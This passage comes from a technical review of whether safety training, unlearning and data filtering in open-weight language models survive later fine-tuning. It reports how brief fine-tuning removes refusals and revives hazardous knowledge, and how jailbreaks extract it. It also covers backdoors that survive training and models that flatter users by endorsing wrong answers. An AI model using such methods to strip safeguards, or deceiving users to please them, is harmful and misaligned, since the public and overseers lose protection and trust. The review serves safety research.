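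TamperBench also includes base models alongside their chat versions, which gives a rough control for safety training. If that training had removed harmful abilities, the chat versions should end up less harmful than the base models after the same tampering. The Llama 3 chat versions ended up slightly more harmful, apparently because their answers were better. The Qwen3 chat versions ended up less harmful. The four-billion-parameter chat model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 after malicious tampering, against 0.84 for the base model, and its worst-case score was 0.85, against 0.89. Some of Qwen's post-training may therefore have had a small lasting effect. The comparison is imperfect because chat versions differ from base models in much more than their safety training, and Qwen's developers haven't disclosed the details of theirs.

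### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

One explanation for the fragility is that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning that further training pulls them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises a 2025 theory of this kind by Ji and colleagues, who treat training as data compression and conclude that later fine-tuning weakens what a model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is a million times larger than the safety data, later fine-tuning should weaken the safety behaviour about a million times as much as the behaviour learned in pretraining.

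The theory fits the direction of the change and would explain why unrelated data is enough to cause it. Guo and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that the damage comes from a few harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. Conflict made the damage worse in most of their comparisons, but Llama still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests after they fine-tuned it on the examples with the least conflict.

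But Llama lost a good deal of its pretrained knowledge along with its refusals, and a pure return to pretraining would have left that knowledge intact. Small fine-tuning datasets can also have lasting effects. *Beyond Safe Data* cites earlier experiments in which hidden behaviours planted by researchers, called backdoors, survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. A backdoor responds only to a particular trigger, so later training that never includes the trigger may do little to change it. Ordinary refusals lack this protection, because any training that teaches a model to give direct answers affects the same opening words of its responses.

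### Can brief retraining restore safe behaviour?

When fine-tuning accidentally stops a model from refusing, the safe behaviour does not seem to be permanently lost. In both models that Guo and colleagues tested, training on ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% after the short round of fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after a much longer one. For two of the damaged Llama copies, starting each answer with a refusal phrase reduced harmful answers from 86% to 35% and from 60% to 2%, without any training.

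Others report equally fast repairs. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored safety in five models with a single safety example each and reported no loss of useful ability. *Q-realign* (2026) recovers safety while compressing the model for release, a step many developers take anyway. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), after three repair steps, a damaged model ranked harmful examples almost exactly as the original had, with a correlation of 0.996, but the correlation on ordinary examples had reached only 0.46.

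These repairs may have worked just because refusing is easy to learn. Showing that the refusals were still there, as the hidden abilities were in Jain's story-writing models, would require a control model that never had safety training, and these repairs lack one. Qi and colleagues showed that base models without safety training mostly behave safely once their answers begin with a refusal phrase, so such a model might also learn to refuse from ten examples. The surviving refusal signal inside Llama is better evidence that something remained. A score of 0% harmful answers also doesn't distinguish a repaired model from one that refuses everything, and multiple-choice tests such as MMLU may not reveal the difference.

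Deliberate damage is harder to repair. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs on models that an attacker had trained both to do a useful task, such as writing database queries, and to answer harmful requests. Four existing repair methods often failed when the defender's prompt format differed from the attacker's. When the formats matched, one method reduced harmful answers in Llama-2 from 62% to 22% and barely affected its performance on the main task. With one mismatched pair of formats, the repaired model still gave harmful answers 67% of the time, and its task score fell from 0.61 to 0.08. The paper's own method reduced harmful answers to 19% in that case and kept a task score of 0.49, but it needs a copy of the original safe model to learn from.

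Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, likewise found that retraining only partly restored safety after deliberate damage, and often reduced the models' abilities somewhat. When they alternated damage and repair over several rounds, both became harder and the models' general performance fell. This resembles a loss of plasticity, but they did not test the models on an unrelated new task, so accumulated damage to what the models already knew could also explain it.

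Both changes are therefore grade 1 at most. The harmful ability stays hidden while safety training continues, and the refusals stay lost while ordinary fine-tuning continues, but in most of these experiments a little training of the opposite kind reversed either change.

### Lasting side effects

Safety training can weaken a model's other abilities even when nobody undoes it. In the table of results from Llama and Qwen, Llama's score on MMLU fell from 69% to 63% with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and its score on easy school science questions fell from 82% to 72%. Qwen lost less than one point on MMLU and about three on the science questions. On a reading comprehension test, neither model's score changed by much more than a point.

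The later fine-tuning in the same experiment helps show whether Llama's losses were permanent. Before this fine-tuning, the copy with the most safety training scored 9.7 points below the original chat model on school science. After both models had a short round of fine-tuning with LoRA, the gap was 1.1 points. On MMLU, it narrowed from 5.6 points to 2.9. Most of the missing ability in science, and about half of it in general knowledge, was therefore suppressed or at least easy to relearn. The same fine-tuning also raised the safer copy's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11%, so some of the recovery may have come from weakening its refusals.

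Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that some models scored up to about two points higher on general tests after losing their safety training. They suggest that this restored abilities the training had restricted, but gains that small could have other causes. Making GPT-2 less toxic slightly worsened its perplexity on ordinary text, from 21.7 to 23.3, and left another measure of its writing quality unchanged.

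Heavier interventions can lower general performance much more. One model in TamperBench that had been trained to resist tampering scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. About eight points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

There is less evidence on output diversity. Safety training clearly makes refusals uniform, as the stock openings of Llama-2's answers show, but this is little evidence about the variety of the model's stories or advice. The closest evidence comes from the overconfident mathematics models in an earlier section. Averaging them with the base model largely repaired them. If safety training narrows a model's answers in the same way, that narrowing may also be reversible, but the mathematics experiment did not involve safety training.

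### What developers test before release

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies when refusals fail, whereas it could repair a model served only through its own website. It therefore has to find out before publishing what the model can do without its refusals. Sending harmful requests to the released version doesn't show this, because it tests only the refusals.

The more informative test is to fine-tune the model as a capable attacker might and then measure its dangerous abilities. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, say that developers should treat this test as necessary before releasing weights. They also recommend comparing the result with what existing models can do, because a new release adds little risk if it only matches them. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that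 develops the GLM models, produced the framework jointly, so at least one major developer of open-weight models has endorsed such tests in principle.

Few developers have reported testing their models under adversarial fine-tuning. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way and described the tests in a separate paper. The reports for the other nine families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, mentioned no such tests. None of the ten mentioned training to resist tampering. Developers may have run tests they didn't report, and the survey doesn't cover models released after October 2025.

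Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more cautiously. Because the model's abilities could be used for both attack and defence, the company first gave it to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of staged release, but they do not say whether the evaluations included fine-tuning the model.

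## Unlearning tested by relearning

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge behind a harmful answer, which safety fine-tuning does not train a model to lose. The usual methods lower a model's scores on the unwanted material, often to the level of guessing. But when researchers have trained the unlearned models a little more, the models have usually recovered much of the material.

### Three ways to unlearn

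The most direct approach is to raise the loss on the unwanted data. Gradient difference minimises

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget is the loss on the data to forget, L_retain is the loss on data to keep, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0, this is plain gradient ascent.

L_forget is an average over every token of a text, so it can rise a lot while a fact stays in the weights. Suppose an answer has eight tokens of stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and two tokens of a name, each with a loss of 0.1. If training raises the loss on the stock tokens to 2.5 and doesn't change the loss on the name, the average rises from 0.1 to about 2. The model now seldom begins the sentence, but if the opening words are already in its context, it still gives each token of the name a probability of about 90%.

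A second approach scrambles the model's internal representations. In simplified form, RMU minimises

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h(x) is the model's activation at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the same activation in the original model, u is a random direction and c is a constant. The first term pushes unwanted text x_f towards the random vector, and the second holds ordinary text x_r in place. Later layers then receive noise when the topic is hazardous, so the model guesses. A small change that detects the topic and adds a large vector would be enough to achieve this, and undoing that change would bring the answers back. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers can't read the facts from the activations of RMU models, although jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, still extract them. The facts are missing from the activations but not from the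 weights.

The third family adapts preference training. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works like DPO with only a rejected answer y:

L = −(2/β) · log σ(−βr), where r = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the original model. With β = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to r is 1 at the start and about 0.013 once r reaches −5, when the answer is less than 1% as likely as it was. Gradient ascent pushes the log-probability down equally hard no matter how low it already is, which helps explain why it so often wrecks a model. NPO is gentler, but its training signal fades once the answer is unlikely, even if the knowledge remains in the model. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) add that the formula doesn't specify what should replace the answer, so the probability moves to whatever else is likely under the model.

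One recent variant of the first approach does not need a list of things to forget. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) chose one field to keep, such as medicine, and flattened the model's predictions on text it had generated itself. In a model with one billion parameters, jailbreaks went from succeeding about half the time to almost never, while accuracy on medical questions fell by less than a point. These tests measured only the model's outputs, so they don't show how quickly further training would restore its other abilities.

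### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. The test uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. The developer tries to make the model unlearn all of them. The tester then splits the facts at random into two groups, T and V, fine-tunes the model on T, and asks it about V. If the model answers the V questions correctly, it can't have learned the answers from T, so they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

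They applied this to Llama 3 8B with three collections of facts learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU grouped into subjects with little overlap, and hazardous questions from WMDP. They compared gradient difference, RMU and a simpler method that trains the model on false answers. For the main results, they chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. They used plain statements for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

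The score is the recovery rate:

(accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on all three collections. This rate is a ratio of accuracies with no correction for guessing, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the information survived. On questions with four choices, a model that only guesses would score 25% on average. If the original model scores 80%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, which preserves about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. The correction lowers the figure slightly, but most of what the models seemed to have lost was still there.

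The need to protect other abilities does not explain the failure. Deeb and Roger made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on the material the model was meant to retain fell to 25%. The model had lost most of its usefulness, yet training on T still restored much of its accuracy on historical dates.

Training on T might only remove a general tendency not to answer, and so miss facts that a model suppresses individually. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays with the upper half of its layers frozen. They then froze the lower half and trained the upper half to unlearn some of the birthdays while preserving others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but training on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

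The test can still miss hidden facts. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, revealing some might not reveal the others. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that facts were hidden, but a low one is weaker evidence that they are gone.

### Why the facts must be independent

If the facts in V followed from those in T, training on T would newly teach the model the facts in V, and a model with no hidden knowledge would appear to have some. The original WMDP was unsuitable because it contained near-duplicates, including two versions of a question about a program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. It also had many questions that tested a shared skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785.

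Independence also lets the tester train for longer. An ordinary relearning test has to stay short because it may otherwise teach the material again, whereas no amount of training on T should teach the model an unrelated fact in V. However, the method works only for facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a skill that is hard to divide into independent pieces, and many of the capabilities that worry developers are also skills.

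Using invented birthdays also made a control possible. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because this was the highest score from many runs. The facts from pretraining had no such control, so those results depend on the questions being as independent as they look.

### Why facts added by fine-tuning flatter the method

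Many experiments teach a model invented facts and then remove them, because the researchers then know what the model learned and when. Using invented facts makes unlearning look more effective than it is. On the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on false answers, but high for RMU. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, the never-taught control would have scored about 35%, so the first two methods may have really removed most of the facts.

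Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. The frozen-layer experiment fits this explanation, because gradient difference could not change the layers that stored the birthdays and only hid them. Facts from pretraining appear in many documents, and a model may store them in a more distributed way. Whatever the cause, a method that succeeds on invented facts may fail on knowledge from pretraining, which is usually what developers want to remove.

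The result was also sensitive to small flaws in the data. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave a few names two different birthdays, and training on T did recover the facts with that version. Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and most of the facts then stayed lost under those two methods.

### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by two questions. Forgetting is *catastrophic* if the model also loses what it was supposed to keep, and *reversible* if brief relearning restores what it was supposed to forget. The two answers give four regimes. These examples come from Yi-6B, which originally scored 79% on the data to forget and 66% on the data to keep:

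| Regime | Example | To forget: unlearned | To forget: relearned | To keep: unlearned | To keep: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Gradient ascent with a penalty for drift, one request | 66–71% | about 77% | 53–59% | about 65% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Random labels, 100 requests, low learning rate | 0.1% | 81% | 0.4% | 65% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Random labels, 100 requests, high learning rate | 0% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
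| Seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic | Updates to the most influential weights, 50 requests | 38% | 47% | 56% | 58% |

The two catastrophic cases had almost identical scores after unlearning but opposite results after relearning, like the gradient ascent runs described earlier. Jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and compressing the weights to lower precision would not have revealed this difference, because they all failed to extract knowledge once a model had collapsed, even when relearning could restore it.

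The last row shows the regime developers want, but the loss is only "seemingly" irreversible because the relearning used none of the forgotten material, as in the similar run described earlier. The unlearning also lowered performance by about ten points on the data the model was meant to retain.

Some results fall between the regimes. After 100 requests at the high learning rate, NPO left accuracy on the data to be forgotten at 38%, and relearning raised it only to 57%, recovering less than half of the loss. Xu and colleagues list a milder NPO run as reversible, but its accuracy was 71.6% after unlearning and 71.2% after relearning, so the small loss did not reverse. They acknowledge that exact thresholds are hard to define.

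Xu and colleagues found that the distance a model's activations had moved during unlearning predicted recovery better than its accuracy did. They measured this distance along the activations' two main directions of variation and averaged it over the layers. After 100 unlearning requests using gradient ascent, it was about 12 in a model that later recovered and 133 in one that didn't, though accuracy on the data to forget was already below 10% in both. In the most selective case, the activations moved about three times as far on the data to forget as on the data to keep.

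### How harmless training revives forgotten facts

Relearning can also happen by accident. A company might fine-tune an unlearned model on its own harmless data and restore information that the developer had removed. Earlier work, including the BLUR benchmark, attributed this mainly to topics shared by the fine-tuning data and the removed information, so that training on text about wizards would revive Harry Potter trivia.

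Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that evidence. The datasets in BLUR differed in size, so one pass through a larger dataset involved more training. When they gave each dataset the same number of steps and took the best result during training, datasets on related topics lost most of their advantage. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

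They proposed that shared sentence structure matters more, and tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They unlearned ten of the authors and then tried to revive the answers to questions asking for an author's full name. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. To compare wording, they used

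similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Cat" and "cart", for example, score 0.75. The name questions about different authors scored 0.45 against the forgotten ones, and the other questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on similarly worded name questions about different authors restored the forgotten names within a few updates. Training on questions about the same authors restored none, even though those questions contained the names. The weakness in the first formula seems to explain this. Unlearning raised the loss much more on stock phrases than on the names, and training on the same phrases made the names accessible again.

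Yoon and colleagues therefore reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the change would not be tied to a single phrase. After 50 unlearning steps on the reworded questions, relearning on the name questions about different authors no longer restored any names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so unlearning did less damage to the rest of its knowledge. On questions about the other 190 authors, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning.

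This is good evidence that wording can determine whether hidden facts return. It is weaker evidence that rewording deletes them, because the model had learned about the authors through fine-tuning, which makes removal look easier. Deeb and Roger had already used several wordings of each fact when they unlearned knowledge from pretraining, and most of it still came back. The question format shared by T and V may have contributed to this recovery. That wouldn't undermine their conclusion, because the format can make a fact accessible but can't supply the answer.

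The finding is a problem for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service. They can screen customers' data for a forbidden topic, but this would miss a dataset that resembles the unlearned material only in its phrasing.

### Hazardous knowledge in tens of steps

The broadest comparison of step counts comes from Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They took nine versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model whose hazardous knowledge developers had tried to remove or lock away, and counted the training steps each needed to pass 60% on the biology questions in WMDP. They repeated this at several learning rates. These are the results for one method from each family, with the ordinary model for comparison:

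| Model | Score before training | Steps to pass 60%, fastest setting | Result at the slowest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 23% | 50 | 44% after 510 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 23 | 56% after 510 steps |
| NPO | 28% | 40 | 51% after 510 steps |
| Ordinary model | 48% | 10 | Passed after 93 steps |

All nine versions passed 60% within 20 to 66 steps on average at their fastest settings, but seven of them had not passed it after 510 steps at the slowest setting. Someone who tested a model only at the slowest setting might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

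The speed alone doesn't prove that the models recovered old knowledge. The ordinary model scored only 48% before training, so to reach 60% it had to learn something new, whether biology or how to handle the questions. Some of the unlearned models' gains must also have come from new learning. The comparison also lacks a matched control that was never trained on hazardous biology. The closest substitute is a different model whose developers had filtered that material out of its pretraining data. It needed about 126 steps at the fastest setting, although it started from 41%. The unlearned models took roughly 20% to 50% as many steps, which suggests that they had kept a substantial head start, but the models differ in too many ways for the ratio to be precise.

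### Unlearning a behaviour

Tang and Khanna applied unlearning to deception, aiming to change what a model does with its knowledge. Their two models, each with about 32 billion parameters, usually answered trivia correctly when asked neutrally. When the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, told them to please the user, they often endorsed the user's wrong answer. Unlearning has to remove the link between this pressure and the false answer while preserving the model's knowledge of the fact.

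A straightforward method is to train the model to respond under pressure exactly as it does without pressure. This nearly eliminated the deception but taught the model to ignore its instructions more generally. It kept a secret when told to in 2 of 30 cases, compared with 27 or 28 before. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests did not decline, so the usual checks for side effects would not have revealed the damage. Tang and Khanna's method, PACT, adds a short acknowledgement of the pressure to each honest example and also trains on ordinary instructions. It removed about as much deception, and the models still kept the secret in 25 and 28 of the 30 cases.

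Neither method made the removal last. These are the shares of test questions on which PACT models gave the user's false answer under pressure, according to an automatic check:

| Model | Original | After unlearning | After ten steps on the unlearned examples | After ten steps on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71% | 3% | 59% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63% | 7% | 79% | 78% |

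A rough control suggests that this was partly recovery and not just fast learning. The same ten steps made the original models give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had resisted. But the models were hardest to sway on those questions, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

Harmless training did not bring the deception back. In the versions that Tang and Khanna tested, 100 steps of training on honest answers to neutral questions left the deception rates at 2% to 6%. A likely reason is that this training never included the trigger, which here is the pressure to please the user. Backdoors survive harmless training for the same reason.

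### Moving the weights further away

Several methods try to make removal last without retraining the model from scratch. One is based on the observation that unlearned weights often end up close to the original ones, so further training can easily move them back. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Siddiqui and colleagues in which fine-tuning image classifiers only on the data to keep was enough to bring back forgotten examples. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues propose regularising the weights so that unlearning moves them further from the original ones.

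This could help in theory, because in the standard worst-case analysis of gradient descent, the number of steps grows with the square of the distance to a solution. But Rosati and colleagues doubt that developers can make much use of this relationship. A pretrained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks, and they report that gradient ascent methods designed to increase the distance have been ineffective.

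Distance from the original weights can also be misleading, because the original is only one of many solutions. In the earlier model that outputs a·b·x, any weights with ab = 1 solve the task. If unlearning moves (a, b) from (1, 1) to (10, 0), the weights are about 9 units from the original and the output is zero. But (10, 0.1) is also a solution, only 0.1 away, and one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 reaches it.

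Xu and colleagues found support for a weaker version of the idea. Large movement went with lasting loss, although they measured movement in activations, not weights. In their clearest cases, it also destroyed abilities the model was supposed to keep. A useful method would have to move the model far from every set of weights that supports the unwanted capability, while keeping it close to one that supports everything else.

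### Practising against relearning

Meta-learning methods simulate relearning during unlearning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) periodically copy the model and train the copy on the unwanted data to reactivate the capability. They then compute the changes that would unlearn it in the copy and apply them to the main model.

Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary unlearning may only switch off the parts of the network that produce the capability, turning them into silent units. These units get little or no gradient, so the developer can't erase them. The copy would switch them back on, which would let unlearning reach their weights. This hypothesis would explain why running an ordinary method for longer often fails.

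MUDMAN also restricts which weights can change. If g_u is the unlearning gradient for a weight and g_r is the gradient that preserves other abilities, the update uses

g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

MUDMAN changes a weight only when its unlearning and preserving gradients have the same sign. For three weights with unlearning gradients of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2 and preserving gradients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, only the first and third would change. This filter accounted for most of the improvement. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradients, which otherwise shrink as training continues.

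Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier meta-learning method, by 40% at preventing recovery. They had adapted TAR to their set-up and left out its first stage, so this isn't a comparison with the full method. In the test on hazardous biology, they rejected any run that lost more than one percentage point on MMLU, excluding its biology and health questions, so the loss of general knowledge was small, at least as MMLU measures it.

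The largest model in these experiments had only one billion parameters. The researchers also chose the settings for each method by how well it withstood a fixed relearning procedure, and an attacker could use a different one. They say Deeb and Roger's test could show whether their method removes knowledge or just makes it harder to recover, but they did not run it.

Tang and Khanna's experiments show how much the choice of procedure can matter. They added simulated relearning to the simpler of their two methods. After ten steps on deceptive examples, the false answers returned on only 4% and 11% of questions, compared with 65% and 83% without the addition. But 25 examples were enough to defeat it on one model, and relearning at three times the simulated learning rate brought the rates to 73% and 50%. The addition also made each unlearning step take about ten times as much compute, and the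 models followed their instructions even less closely.

### Replacing the weights gradually

A third approach mixes fresh random weights into the old ones. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026), each step computes

θ_new = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·θ_random − η·g_r + cη·g_f

where θ_random is a newly drawn set of random weights, g_r is the gradient on the data to keep, g_f is the gradient on the data to forget, and c sets how strongly the method raises the loss on the latter. With α = 0.99 and no gradients, about 37% of the original weights would remain after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The training on data to keep rebuilds what the model still needs.

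The first half of the formula is shrink-and-perturb, which an earlier section described as a remedy for lost plasticity. The method therefore works very differently from a trap made of dead units. It is meant to erase what the network knows while leaving it able to learn, so if it succeeded, it would reach grade 4 without passing through grade 3.

Tran and Woo measure success by the area under the relearning curve:

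delay = Σ (error on the forgotten data at step t − lowest achievable error)

If the lowest achievable error is zero, a model whose error goes 0.9, 0.3, 0 has a delay of 1.2, and one whose error goes 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0 has a delay of 2.6. They prove that for a convex loss, which has no separate valleys, the delay is at most the starting excess loss times the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Their method is designed to increase both the starting excess loss and this ratio. But raising an upper limit doesn't guarantee a longer delay, and the proof doesn't cover deep networks, because their loss isn't convex.

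They report that their method resists relearning better than existing methods on image classification and generation, while largely preserving accuracy on the retained data. The approach may be harder to apply to a language model, because random weights damage all of the model's abilities at once. Rebuilding a large model's general abilities from a modest sample of text could require a large part of another pretraining run. As with recovery times, taking longer to relearn than a never-trained model would not mean that the removal was more thorough.

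### When a never-trained model recovers too

Dehghani and colleagues used a matched control when they tested whether image classifiers could recover an unlearned class without retraining on any real images. They generated random vectors in the space of the network's internal features and ran the classifier on them. They kept the vectors it labelled with the highest confidence as examples of the remaining classes, and relabelled those with the lowest confidence as the unlearned class. They then retrained only the final layer on these artificial examples and tested the classifier on real images.

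This procedure could largely restore the class that several recent unlearning methods had targeted, with little loss of accuracy on the other classes. Dehghani and colleagues then ran the same procedure on classifiers retrained without the class. Only some of the unlearned models recovered more than these controls did. In the rest, the recovery was not evidence of leftover knowledge, because features learned from cats and horses can be good enough to identify dogs even in a network never trained on dogs.

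## Keeping a capability out of the weights

Unlearning has to erase knowledge that a model has already stored, and the usual methods leave much of it behind. Developers can avoid this problem by releasing weights that never held the knowledge. The simplest way is to leave the relevant text out of the pretraining data. They can also unlearn a capability and train a new network to imitate the resulting model, or steer the capability into a small set of weights during pretraining and delete those weights afterward.

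### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. They filtered the text as follows:

1. A language model read 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics and picked out technical terms, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
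2. A text search flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms.
3. In the strict version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and removed only those it judged relevant.

The strict filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in the last phase. It was deliberately crude: in a test on a mixture of papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so those given filtered data trained on some of the remaining text more than once. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter increased computation by less than 1%.

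The models then answered the biology questions from WMDP. Many of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set aside the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered model scored 35%, where chance is 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models scored at about chance. On general tests, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

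To see how easily a model could regain the knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned it on papers from the same field for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless text often undoes unlearning. Here, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

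### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, because filtering had not affected their ability to read and reason. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from answering well, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

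Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters that another group had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and examples in the prompt could more easily get it to behave harmfully. They suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn precise science but can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text. If so, filtering could keep out knowledge of a particular pathogen but not a willingness to help with harmful requests.

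They also tried teaching the model false biology by mixing rewritten papers full of errors into the last phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### The 2026 re-test

O'Brien and colleagues attribute the filtered models' slow learning to missing knowledge. Rosati and colleagues challenge this interpretation in the paper that contains the two-weight example. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and gradient descent can learn faster from some than from others. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the strictly filtered and unfiltered models without changing the models' outputs, then fine-tuned every version in the same way.

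They trained the models on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 others. These are the averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives medians:

| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
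| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rewriting the filtered model closed the gap in training accuracy and reduced the gap on new questions from about 15 points to 6. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it slower than the original filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the biology text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own, but they limit this conclusion to these runs and this training budget.

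The re-test clearly shows that slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is absent, since a model that has the knowledge can relearn just as slowly. The evidence that filtering made no difference is weaker. An attacker would use whichever version of either model relearns fastest, but Rosati and colleagues did not report a run with a faster version of the unfiltered model. If rewriting sped up the unfiltered model too, the filtered model might still relearn more slowly.

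The two experiments also measured different things. Rosati and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions, including the easily guessed ones, so some of the improvement may come from learning to guess. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 34 times as many steps. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because there were only 100 new questions, and the variation between the three runs doesn't capture this error.

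Two of the original findings don't depend on how fast the models learn. The filtered models knew less before any fine-tuning, and rewriting the weights cannot change that because it leaves the outputs the same. Harmless fine-tuning also failed to bring the knowledge back, and the re-test did not check that finding. But the 10,000-step figure comes from particular attacks on the released models and is not a guaranteed minimum.

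### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter may discard a whole article about farming because of one paragraph on animal disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the tokens related to the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field, and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, which is closely related.

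To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features of an existing language model that responded to medical text. They marked the tokens that strongly activated these features in a sample of documents, then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the pretraining text. In one version, the flagged tokens stayed in the new model's input, but the model got no training signal for predicting them. A stricter version also replaced each flagged token in the input with a placeholder.

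In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering damaged medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, but it did less damage to knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered one. To match the largest model filtered with the placeholder method, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train that model. With document filtering, it would need about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

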